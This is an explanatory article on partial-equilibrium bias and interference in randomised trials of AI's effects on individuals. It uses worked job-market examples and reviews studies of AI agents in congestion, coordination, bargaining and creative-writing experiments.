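# Partial-equilibrium bias in trials of AI's effects on individuals

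## What does a trial of individual AI users measure?

In an individual-level trial of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers give an AI system to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who did not get it. Researchers use such trials to estimate how much AI raises productivity, how far it could help someone do harm, and how well it persuades. Partial-equilibrium bias is the error of treating the result as a forecast of what would happen if everyone had the AI. During the trial, most of the world stays the same. For example, a job applicant with a chatbot competes against applicants without one, and employers read cover letters as they always have. If every applicant had a chatbot, the competition would change, and so would the way employers read the letters. The effect of universal use may therefore be smaller or larger than the trial's estimate, or have the opposite sign.

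*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a well-known 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang with 453 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT cut the time they spent on writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised the assessed quality of their work by 18 per cent. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject, some with traditional resources and some with a language model. The model raised average performance, but participants who were poor at eliciting and checking its answers gained little or did worse.

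Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do or how well they do it. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the word a misnomer because it suggests an improvement and some trials find none, but they still use it. They interviewed 16 people who run such studies. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, all but one assigned AI at random, and the median study had 110 participants. Organisations also disagree about the scope of the term. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift to bad actors, while OpenAI has applied the word to changes from one model version to the next. In the broad sense, uplift includes AI's effect on a lawyer's brief as well as on a terrorist's plan, and it can be negative.

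### Potential outcomes, and other people's

Each participant in a trial has two potential outcomes, one with the AI and one without it. The effect on her is the difference between them, but nobody can observe both. With random assignment, only chance separates the users from the control group (the people without the AI), so the control group's average estimates how the users would have done without it. The difference between the two groups' averages then estimates the average effect. This is the uplift over whatever the control group had instead of AI, which varies from basic internet search to human experts.

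All this assumes that a participant has only two potential outcomes. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It requires a person's outcome under a given treatment to be the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive", in Donald Rubin's 1986 wording, which NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* quotes. SUTVA also requires the treatment to be the same for everyone who gets it, which fails if a vendor updates the chatbot during the trial and some participants use the old version and others the new. Partial-equilibrium bias comes from violations of the first requirement, when one person's outcome depends on whether others have the treatment. This dependence is called interference.

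Whether there is interference depends on the outcome researchers measure. Suppose a trial like Anand and Idan's scores each participant's work against a fixed standard. One person's score then depends little on whether another participant had a language model, so SUTVA plausibly holds. If a university used the same scores to fill 20 places, whether a participant got a place would depend on everyone else's score, and SUTVA would fail for the same people using the same tool.

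Without SUTVA, the number of potential outcomes grows exponentially with the number of people. A hundred people can have or lack AI in 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, and each combination might in principle lead to a different result for any one of them. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, conclude that there is no longer a single canonical effect for a trial to estimate, so researchers have to say which comparison they want.

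Contamination, which is easily confused with interference, occurs when members of the control group obtain the treatment themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a workplace example of each. A control participant who hears about the tool from colleagues and starts using it contaminates the trial, whereas an employee with the tool who passes AI-written templates to a colleague without it creates interference. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects contamination to be far worse in AI trials than in drug trials, because a patient in a control group usually cannot get the drug, while anybody online can open a chatbot.

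Contamination and interference through competition need different remedies. Researchers can reduce contamination by locking down laptops, monitoring usage or offering amnesty to participants who admit breaking the rules. These measures don't prevent interference through competition, because control participants who follow every rule still have to compete with the AI users.

### Keeping track of how many others have the AI

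Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, greatly reduce the number of potential outcomes. They divide the population into groups, such as villages or schools, and assume that a person's average outcome depends only on whether she has the treatment and what share of her group has it. That share is called the saturation, written p. Let t be 1 for a person with AI and 0 for a person without. Then Y(t,p) is the average outcome of a person with treatment t when a share p of the group is treated. This assumption is enough to state the problem exactly, but it fails if, for example, a team's results depend on whether the manager or the trainee has the AI, because the share doesn't show who has it.

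The direct contrast is the average difference between treated and untreated people at a given saturation:

Y(1,p) − Y(0,p)

An ordinary trial estimates this quantity. The global treatment effect is the average difference between a world where everyone has the treatment and a world where nobody does:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

A spillover effect is the effect on a person of other people's treatment when her own stays fixed. For someone without AI, the spillover effect at saturation p is Y(0,p) − Y(0,0), the difference between her outcome when a share p of the group has AI and her outcome when nobody does. For someone with AI, it is Y(1,p) minus her outcome if she were the only person in the group with AI.

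The literature uses several names for the direct contrast. Baird and colleagues call it the "value of treatment", while *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), following the epidemiological statisticians Hudgens and Halloran, uses "direct causal effect". Karwa and colleagues reserve "direct treatment effect" for the case where nobody else is exposed. The ordinary term "average treatment effect" is the most misleading. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines it as the expected difference between assigning everyone to treatment and assigning everyone to control. Taken literally, that is the global treatment effect, which a comparison of users with non-users recovers only if SUTVA holds.

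### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

In a simple example, 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs. Employers allocate the jobs in proportion to application strength, so an applicant's chance of getting one is ten times her share of the total strength. Without AI, every application has strength 1 and every applicant has a 10 per cent chance. Using AI doubles an application's strength.

If one person uses AI, the total strength is 99 + 2 = 101. Her chance is 10 × 2/101, or 19.8 per cent, and everyone else's is 10 × 1/101, or 9.9 per cent. With 50 users, the total is 150, and the chances are 13.3 per cent for users and 6.7 per cent for non-users. With 100 users, the total is 200, each person has a strength of 2, and everyone's chance is back to 10 per cent.

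| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Direct contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 9.9% | 9.9 points |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
| 99 | 10.1% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10% | – | – |

Researchers who gave AI to a random half of these applicants would correctly find that it makes users twice as likely as non-users to get a job. But there are 10 jobs with or without AI, so the global treatment effect is zero. The users' gain is entirely displacement, a gain to treated people that comes at the expense of untreated ones. If using the chatbot also takes each applicant an hour, the trial would still show a large benefit, but the global effect would be negative because everyone would have the same chance of a job as before and an hour less.

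When 99 applicants use AI and one doesn't, that one is half as likely to succeed as each of the others. Each applicant therefore has a good reason to use AI, even though it does nothing for applicants as a whole.

### The bias, step by step

The gap between the direct contrast and the global treatment effect follows from simple algebra. Start with the global effect, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), and add and subtract the two averages that the trial observes, Y(1,p) and Y(0,p). The total does not change, but it now falls into three pieces:

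global effect = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,p)] + [Y(1,p) − Y(0,p)] + [Y(0,p) − Y(0,0)]

The middle piece is the direct contrast. Moving it to the other side gives the bias:

direct contrast − global effect = −[Y(1,1) − Y(1,p)] − [Y(0,p) − Y(0,0)]

The bracket Y(1,1) − Y(1,p) is the change in outcomes for people who already have AI when everyone else gets it too. Among the job applicants it is negative, because users lose their edge as others catch up. The bracket Y(0,p) − Y(0,0) is the effect of the trial's level of AI use on people without AI. It is also negative among the applicants, because users take jobs that non-users would have had. The formula subtracts both brackets, so both losses lead to overestimation. With half the applicants using AI, each bracket is −3.3 points, and together they account for the direct contrast of 6.7 points (the 0.1 difference is due to rounding).

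A small trial barely affects the control group, but its result can still be biased because the users' advantage would shrink if others adopted AI. With a single user, the control group's chances fall only from 10 to 9.9 per cent. The user's own chance, however, would fall from 19.8 to 10 per cent if everyone else used AI too, and that fall accounts for 9.8 of the 9.9 points of bias.

The bias is zero when there is no interference, because both brackets are then zero. It is also zero if the brackets cancel, for instance if non-users lose three points at the trial's saturation and users then gain three as everyone else joins, but there is no general reason to expect this.

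A trial also misses spillovers that fall equally on users and non-users. Suppose AI-written applications swamp recruiters, so that everyone waits a month longer for an answer. The delay affects both arms of the trial equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other, even though every applicant would bear it in full if everyone used AI.

Some statisticians think SUTVA gets more attention than it deserves. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, endorses Spiegelman's view that the assumption is "mostly not necessary" for valid causal estimates, because analysts can now model spillovers directly. That is persuasive where the data contain the needed variation, but an ordinary trial has only one saturation. It supplies Y(1,p) and Y(0,p), while Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) have to come entirely from the model. The post's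 author admits that separating out spillovers is an ill-posed problem that can't be solved without reasonable prior assumptions. Experimenters can get the needed variation from two-stage randomisation, in which they set a different saturation for each group and then pick individuals within it.

### Partial and general equilibrium

In economics, a partial-equilibrium analysis examines the effect of one change while holding prices, competitors' behaviour and institutions fixed, whereas a general-equilibrium analysis lets all of them adjust. The economist Bellemare notes that people in his field sometimes call SUTVA the "partial equilibrium" assumption. The label fits because a trial compares two sets of people who face the same prices and the same rivals, so the comparison cannot show how universal use would affect either. Munro, Wager and Xu (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*,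 prove a version of this for markets in which people affect one another only through prices. As the market grows, the direct effect in a standard trial converges to the difference between treated and untreated people with market prices held fixed.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) uses a textbook case from Heckman and colleagues, a subsidy for college tuition. Suppose researchers offer the subsidy to a few hundred school leavers and compare their enrolment with that of a control group. The subsidy makes college cheaper for the treated group without changing the extra pay that a degree brings, so more of them enrol. But if the government offers it to every school leaver, many more people graduate, employers no longer have to pay as much extra for a degree, and college becomes less attractive. The small trial misses this fall in extra pay, so it overstates how much a subsidy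 for everyone would raise enrolment. In one set-up that Heckman and colleagues discuss, ignoring the fall puts the estimate off by a factor of about ten.

Researchers who run AI trials often know about this limit. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which an online retail platform added AI to search, product descriptions and other parts of the shop. It warns that the effects may differ once competing platforms deploy similar technology.

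### Which way the error runs

In every example so far, the trial has overestimated the effect. People compete for jobs and degrees, and competition tends to push the error in that direction. Baird and colleagues give further examples, such as job training that adds no jobs and grant-writing workshops for a fixed pool of money. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) measured such an overestimate at Airbnb. The researchers randomised some listings one by one and others in clusters of similar listings, which are the most likely to compete with each other. Comparing the two designs, they attributed 32.60 per cent of the one-by-one estimate to interference. They treat this figure as a lower bound on the bias.

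But where people benefit from each other's treatment, comparing treated and untreated people understates the treatment's effect. A vaccine protects the vaccinated however many others have had it. Once most of a village is vaccinated, the disease stops spreading and the unvaccinated are safe too, so the difference between the two groups shrinks towards zero just when the vaccine is doing the most good. With deworming, treated children soon catch worms again from untreated children, so the two groups look much the same whatever share of children is treated. In Baird and colleagues' stylised account, a trial within a village would find almost no effect, even though treating the entire village works.

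A programme in Bogotá offered families cash on condition that their children attended school. The original researchers drew lots child by child, so some children got the transfer while their brothers and sisters did not. Vazquez-Bare (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments*, reanalysed the 168 households with three registered children. A plain comparison of treated with untreated children shows a difference in attendance of 0.6 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Vazquez-Bare also sorted the children by how many of their siblings got the transfer. Compared with children in households where nobody got it, attendance was 16.4 points higher for a child who was the only one treated, and 14.6 points higher for an untreated child with one treated sibling. The control group had gained almost as much as the treated group,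 so the plain comparison showed almost no difference. Treating all three children rather than none raised attendance by about 11 points. The sample is small and the estimates are rough (the 16.4 has a standard error of 6.6), but the programme seems to have raised attendance, and the plain comparison missed this.

The direction of the bias is not always obvious in advance. In Wager and Xu's example of subsidies for renewable power, extra output from one subsidised producer leaves less demand for the others, which dampens the subsidies' effect. But if the subsidies also lead new renewable firms to replace conventional ones, interference can amplify the effect. The same uncertainty applies to AI wherever it both increases competition and creates something others can use.

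### When the trial is right as it stands

The direct contrast is usually the correct number for a decision about one person. An applicant deciding whether to use a chatbot cannot change what the other 99 applicants do, so she needs Y(1,p) − Y(0,p) at the saturation she actually faces, not the global treatment effect of zero. A ministry that plans to give the chatbot to every job seeker does need the global effect. If it relies on the trial instead, it will pay for a program that creates no additional jobs.

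Even the applicant has to know which saturation the trial measured, and she may not be able to infer it from the share of participants who got the AI. Baird and colleagues mention a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80 per cent of those, so the true saturation was 20 per cent, not 80. The gap can be larger in AI trials. If half of 110 participants get a chatbot and all 110 then look for work in a city of millions, they compete almost entirely with people outside the trial, so the relevant saturation is the share of the city's job seekers who already use AI. Paskov and colleagues stress how deeply embedded such tools now are in everyday work, so that share is no longer zero and will probably change. In the example, an applicant who relied on a trial run when AI had its first user would expect it to add 9.9 points to her chances, but it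 would add only 5 if she were the last to adopt it.

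## How can one person's use of AI change the results of others?

Partial-equilibrium bias arises when one person's use of AI changes the results of other users or of non-users. A trial makes universal use look better than it would be when these changes are losses, and worse when they are gains. The changes can occur through at least six channels, and a single tool can act through several at once.

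### Six channels and their signs

In the example of 100 applicants for ten jobs, an applicant who gets a job because of AI takes it from someone else, so a trial will overstate the benefit of AI. Sellers who use AI to win customers from each other are in a similar position, except that their competition also changes prices.

Congestion arises when AI use overloads something people share, such as a road, a booking system or a journal's referees. Competition for ten jobs doesn't change the number of jobs, but congestion can reduce the total available to everyone. If AI doubles the number of papers submitted, referees fall behind and every author waits longer. A trial again overstates AI's benefit and, as with the swamped recruiters, a delay that affects both arms equally doesn't change its result.

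Knowledge passed from users to non-users has the opposite effect. If a student with a chatbot learns a better method and explains it to a friend without one, the friend's marks go up too. A trial that compares the two students then understates the benefit, as the plain comparison did in Bogotá.

Some benefits of AI appear only when other people use it too. An assistant that arranges meetings by exchanging messages with other people's assistants is useless to its first owner but saves everyone time once all have it. Bottlenecks at work can have the same effect. For example, a programmer may write code faster with AI but have to wait for reviewers who don't yet have it. In these cases, a trial with few users underestimates the benefits of widespread use.

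Loss of variety matters when something is more valuable for being different from the alternatives. If a chatbot steers every novelist towards the same plot, each novel may be better written but worth less to a reader who has read the others. Judges in trials usually rate one piece of work at a time, so their ratings can reflect the better writing without measuring how similar the pieces are.

Finally, opponents such as examiners, negotiators and defenders against cyberattacks have little reason to change their habits for a handful of AI users, but they do once AI is common. Their response usually reduces the users' gain, so the trial overestimates it. The response can also help or hurt non-users. If a university replaces essays with oral exams, students who never used AI have to take them too, but opponents who don't use AI themselves may end up better off than before by adapting.

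| Channel | Users, as others join them | Non-users, as others adopt AI | A trial with few users is usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry for fixed places | lose | lose | too optimistic |
| Congestion | lose | lose | too optimistic |
| Knowledge passed on | gain or stay the same | gain | too pessimistic |
| Gains that need others to adopt | gain | little change | too pessimistic |
| Loss of variety | lose | may gain by being rare | too optimistic |
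| Adaptation by opponents | lose | gain or lose | too optimistic |

The signs in the table are tendencies. An experiment with simulated drivers shows that the sign for congestion in particular can change with the share of people affected.

### Fifty agents on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents commuted every day by one of two identical roads. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters who chose it, so everyone's journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all took the same road. Each agent was a separate call to the same small GPT model and received its own recent travel times and a daily message.

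When the message named only the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the busy road, apparently expecting the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten simulated populations escaped this state in 100 rounds.

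The researchers also varied how many agents in a population of 20 got the warning, while the rest received only the previous day's travel times. With 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 agents warned, the average journey took 71, 65, 69, 80 and 95 minutes. Warning a quarter of the agents helped because those who had only the travel times tended to rush to the emptier road, and the warned agents offset this by staying on the road they were using. A city that tried the warning on a quarter of its drivers would find that it cut the average journey by six minutes, but warning everybody would make the average journey 24 minutes longer than warning nobody.

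### People among the agents

People behaved differently. In twelve all-human groups of 20, the average journey took about 62 minutes whether or not the message included the warning. Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed groups, in which 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 participants were GPT agents and everyone got the warning. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and people took it more often when there were more agents: 65 per cent of the time with five agents, 83 per cent with ten and 91 per cent with fifteen. People adapted without knowing how many agents were in their group. When asked afterwards what share of the group was AI, they guessed between 63 and 69 per cent on average, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

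| Agents among 20 seats | Agent seats (minutes) | Human seats (minutes) | Difference | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | −0.1 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 9.3 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 36.7 | 71.0 |
| 20 | 96 | – | – | 96 |

The difference column shows the direct contrast between having an agent drive and driving oneself. The global effect is the change from the first row to the last, about 34 extra minutes. With five agents in the group, the contrast is practically zero, so a trial at that saturation would suggest that delegating to an agent adds no travel time. With fifteen, the contrast of 37 minutes is close to the global effect, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The agents' journeys are 16 minutes shorter than they would be if the last five people also delegated, and those five people's journeys are 18 minutes shorter than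 in an all-human group. The group average of 71 minutes is also misleading, because it looks like a moderate loss for everyone when the agent seats bore all of the loss and the human seats saved time.

Comparisons across rows are rough because the all-human and all-agent groups ran at different times from the mixed ones, and the agents had no money at stake. The result also depends heavily on the model. The same warning increased average travel time by only about three minutes for Claude Haiku agents and five for Gemini agents. When the original GPT model was allowed to reason before answering, its agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning and never converged on one road. Agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did converge on one road at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning.

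How well such results apply to people depends on whether they or their AI agents make the decision. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same message, whereas in the all-human groups some participants nearly always followed the tip, others nearly always avoided it, and the two habits roughly balanced. The all-agent result is therefore a poor guide to how people choose for themselves, though it is more informative about people who delegate the choice to agents built on the same model. Ezaki and colleagues did not test the case in between, where people ask the same chatbot for advice and then decide. Evidence from bargaining and writing, below, suggests that people change enough of what an AI proposes to restore some of the differences between them.

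### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a group's results when each user had a separate agent with its results when a single coordinating agent served everyone. The comparison covered 77 scenarios across four settings, each with something too scarce to satisfy all the users. The figures here are for Claude Opus 5, with separate agents that could message one another.

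In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. In the second, four programmers wanted their fixes merged before a release deadline. Separate agents scored 81 per cent and the coordinator 92 per cent. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each success required moving a routine patient to another slot. Separate agents secured appointments for 71 per cent of the urgent patients, and the coordinator for 84 per cent. In the last setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

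The causes of the losses varied. In the computing setting, agents became more passive as the group grew. In groups of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66 per cent ever acted, compared with only 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the joint orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message that contained the request. Simple rules removed some of the losses. Once the clinic agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, use what they heard from other callers and book before ending the call, their success rate rose to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's.

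*Worse Together* shows that a test of one agent serving one user poorly predicts what happens when everybody has an agent. The models could handle each request, but the groups still left much of the value unclaimed. The study had no arm without AI, so it doesn't show whether the users would have done better on their own.

Whether better AI agents help a group can depend on how scarce the resource they share is. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete repeatedly for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, populations of diverse models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that tossed a biased coin. When it could serve more than about half, the learning populations almost never overloaded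 it. These results suggest that seven electric cars would do better with simple software if they shared two charging stations, but with sophisticated software if they shared five.

The coin-tossing agents had an advantage, however, because Johnson set their probability of trying to the ratio of capacity to population, which the others had to discover. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, although Johnson reports that much larger commercial models did even worse in the same game. The most successful agents did best when the group did worst. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, but these agents won 84 per cent of the time because an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away. A trial that measured only their results would make the technology look successful.

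### When users pass on what they know

When AI users share knowledge with people in the comparison group, a trial should underestimate AI's benefits, and there is weak evidence of this among academics. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), an observational study, compares authors who appear to write with AI with authors who don't. Because AI users might pass on benefits to their co-authors, the study excludes comparison authors with links to AI users. Excluding those whose links predate the AI users' adoption of AI gives estimated productivity gains of about 20 per cent in 2023, 47 per cent in 2024 and 81 per cent in 2025. Excluding those with links at any time gives 25, 51 and 88 per cent. The slightly higher estimates are consistent with AI users having helped their co-authors. But authors without links to AI users may also differ in other ways, and according to the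 study, this check does not put a limit on the size of the spillover.

Shared knowledge can also cause congestion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by the team behind the road experiment, agents sent jobs to two servers. One had recovered from a failure, but the official status report still listed it as down. In the final round, nine jobs were left. The recovered server could take six and the other server could take two. When the agents learned that a job had just succeeded on the recovered server, four of the five models tested sent nearly every job there, so about six jobs finished and the other server sat idle.

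Sharing the discovery still raised the number of jobs finished by agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from 2.1 to 6.0. But in a variant where the recovered server could take only three jobs, sharing lowered the number for GPT-6 Luna from 4.7 to 3.8. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about its use, raised GPT-6.1 Sol's total to 7.25 out of eight. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.1. The agents needed some difference between them to avoid making the same choice.

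### Do non-users gain when others delegate?

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for spillovers among people. They recruited 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, to trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. After nine turns, everyone kept what they had gained. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate made the move without asking for approval. All three players in a game had access to the same kind of help, and each decided privately on each turn whether to use it.

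Players affect one another's results here because a trade needs a partner, every trade changes which later trades are possible, and every offer reveals something about what the proposer values. If the Delegate makes better offers than people do, the players who trade with its users should benefit too.

The results suggest, but don't establish, that people who don't use AI gain when others do. In games with the Delegate, players who made all their proposals themselves earned 0.218 on a scale where 1 is the largest gain the whole group could make. That is 21.6 per cent more than the 0.179 earned by players in an earlier experiment without AI. The p-value for the difference is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction for multiple comparisons. These players also chose for themselves whether to use the Delegate, so they may have been better bargainers who saw no need for it, and the group can include people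 who used the Delegate only to answer offers. Zhu and colleagues call the spillover "robust" in their introduction but later warn against reading the figure causally. They point out that the Advisor games contained about as many good AI-assisted trades, yet non-users gained nothing in those games.

Players who used the Delegate to make proposals earned 0.201, slightly less than the non-users in the same games. Comparing the two would therefore suggest that delegating slightly reduces earnings, although both earned more than players who had no access to AI. If the non-users' gain is a real spillover, this comparison gets the sign of the effect wrong. Comparing whole groups avoids the problem. Access to the Delegate raised a group's total from 0.537 to about 0.62, though this too falls short of significance after correction (p = 0.10), and the baseline comes from the earlier experiment. To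 establish whether the spillover is real, researchers would have to randomly assign who must delegate and who cannot within each group.

The Advisor used the same model as the Delegate but did not measurably raise group totals. Players often did not ask it for an offer, and when they did, they changed 29 per cent of its offers, reducing them more often than increasing them. A person who reviews an AI's suggestions can therefore block ones that would help others as well as ones that would harm them.

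Nobody in that experiment could see who was using AI, but people may react to AI use when they can see it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) labelled the players in three-person groups as human or AI. In mixed groups, AI-labelled players earned 3.5 points a round and human-labelled players earned 4.2. The gap was £0.22 a round when one AI-labelled player faced two human-labelled ones, but only £0.12 when two AI-labelled players faced one human-labelled one. The penalty for being labelled as AI thus depends on how many others in the group have that label, and a test with only one AI-labelled player would overstate the penalty for groups where most players have the label.

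### Better stories, and more alike

In the best-known study on variety, Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that stories written with AI assistance got higher creativity ratings but resembled one another more. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) lists similar findings from the same period. For example, in three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, an essay by a person added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4.

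Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how variety changes with the share of people using AI. They measure it by drawing two pieces of work at random and asking how different they are on average. If a share x of writers use AI, the two pieces both come from non-users with probability (1−x)², both from users with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1−x). Hence

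variety = (1−x)² × D(non-users) + x² × D(users) + 2x(1−x) × D(mixed pairs)

where D is the average difference within each kind of pair. Average quality, by contrast, rises or falls in a straight line with x.

Suppose that two stories differ by 1 on average if at least one was written without AI, and by only 0.6 if both were AI-assisted. The formula then simplifies to 1 − 0.4x². When a tenth of writers use AI, variety falls by 0.4 per cent, which is too small to notice easily. When half do, it falls by 10 per cent, and when all do, by 40 per cent. The effect of early adoption therefore gives little warning of the later loss. If a human story and an AI-assisted one differ by more than 1 on average, because AI brings in ideas that people rarely have, variety rises at first.

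To find the real values, Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from more than 2,000 online participants. In one task, participants explained why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, or an artist erasing an illusion, while all three AI answers printed in the paper gave drifting dark matter as the cause. Variety fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer, and less when they edited an AI draft or the AI polished theirs. When the AI only supplied ideas and people did the writing, variety stayed close to the human-only level, ending slightly above it for hypotheses and slightly below it for stories. Using five models and a range of personas, instead of one model, also prevented much of the loss.

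The researchers produced most of these curves by mixing work from people told to use AI with work from people who had none. To check this method, they let three groups of 50 people choose whether to use the AI help they were offered. Among those offered a finished answer, half accepted it, and variety was 0.84 times the human-only level (predicted 0.83). Among those offered AI drafts to edit, 53 per cent accepted, and variety was 0.94 (predicted 0.91). Among those offered AI ideas, 67 per cent accepted, and variety was 1.05 (predicted 1.04). The predictions of quality were less accurate, and too high in all three groups. With AI ideas, the predicted quality was 1.05 times the human-only level, but the actual quality was 0.95.

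Researchers disagree about which uses of AI are harmful. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, in which AI-generated ideas reduced variety and AI polishing of people's own ideas preserved it. This is nearly the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues found. The two studies used different tasks, and neither result should be taken as general. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants' ideas were more varied after they talked to a chatbot that asked questions instead of offering answers.

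These writers were not competing with each other, and people who must stand out may use AI differently. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this in two randomised trials, with 200 people writing stories and 400 writing product pitches. Half the participants had AI. Separately, half could win a bonus for the most original entries, while the others got a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality. In the larger trial, AI users who competed on originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven measures than AI users with the quality bonus. They also copied less, with a median of 67 per cent of their three-word phrases coming from the AI, compared with 87 per cent. The smaller trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Even with the originality bonus, AI users in both trials wrote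 less varied work than people without AI. Competition thus seems to reduce the loss of variety without eliminating it, and experience with AI may increase the loss, since participants who had used AI more also copied more.

### A theory of how universal use could lower welfare

All the results so far are measurements, though many come from simulated agents. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a mathematical model instead. Model collapse is the decline in an AI system's output when developers train it on the output of earlier systems. As more people use AI, more AI-generated text enters the training data, so each user slightly worsens the tool for everyone.

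In the model, people work in pairs. A person who works by hand gives up c_h and produces work worth b/2 to each partner. A person who uses AI gives up less, c_a, and produces work worth a/2 to each, where a = b − mx, x is the share of people using AI, and m is the strength of collapse. People copy whichever method leaves them better off. If the task is worth doing by hand (b > 2c_h) and collapse is strong (m > 2c_h − 2c_a), they end up with a mix of AI and human work in which both methods leave them equally well off. Baumann and colleagues prove that everyone is then worse off than if AI had never existed.

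With the paper's illustrative values (b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5, m = 2), everybody earns 2.5 without AI. The first person to use it earns 3, because AI work is still as good as human work and costs 0.5 less. Others follow until half the population uses AI. By then the value of AI work, a, has fallen from 4.5 to 3.5. This cancels the user's saving and makes her work worth less to her partner, so everybody earns 2.25. A trial at the start would find a gain of 0.5, and one at the end would find no difference between users and non-users, but everybody ends up earning 0.25 less than they did without AI.

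The theorem depends on the assumptions that AI work is never better than human work and that its quality can only fall as use spreads. These assumptions exclude any gains from better training methods or from developers filtering their data. In the same model, AI raises welfare for tasks that nobody would do by hand, even when collapse is strong. Where collapse is weak and people would do the task anyway, AI helps if the cost it saves exceeds m. Whether AI helps therefore depends largely on the size of m, which Baumann and colleagues choose for illustration and do not estimate from data.

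## How does a randomized saturation design work?

A randomized saturation design randomizes twice, which provides the variation in saturation that an ordinary trial lacks. Researchers divide the population into groups, such as towns, schools or firms, and draw at random what share of each group will get the treatment. Then they draw at random who gets it within each group. Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 that these two draws are enough to estimate both the effect of a person's own treatment and the spillover effects of other people's. In a 2018 article, Baird and colleagues added formulas for the precision of such experiments and worked out how many groups to assign to each saturation.

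Randomly assigning the share of people treated in each town matters as much as randomly choosing who is treated. If officials chose the shares, they might set higher ones in towns where jobs are scarce, and the scarcity would look like a spillover effect.

### Which comparison measures what

Suppose there are many towns, each with ten jobs and 100 equally good applicants for them. Researchers leave some towns without AI and give it to 25, 50, 75 or all 100 applicants in each of the others. The applicants in the towns without AI are the pure controls, and 10 per cent of them get a job.

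| Saturation | Chance with AI | Chance without AI | Users minus pure controls | Non-users minus pure controls | Average change for the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | – | – | – |
| 25% | 16.0% | 8.0% | +6.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 13.3% | 6.7% | +3.3 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.4% | 5.7% | +1.4 | −4.3 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | – | 0 | – | 0 |

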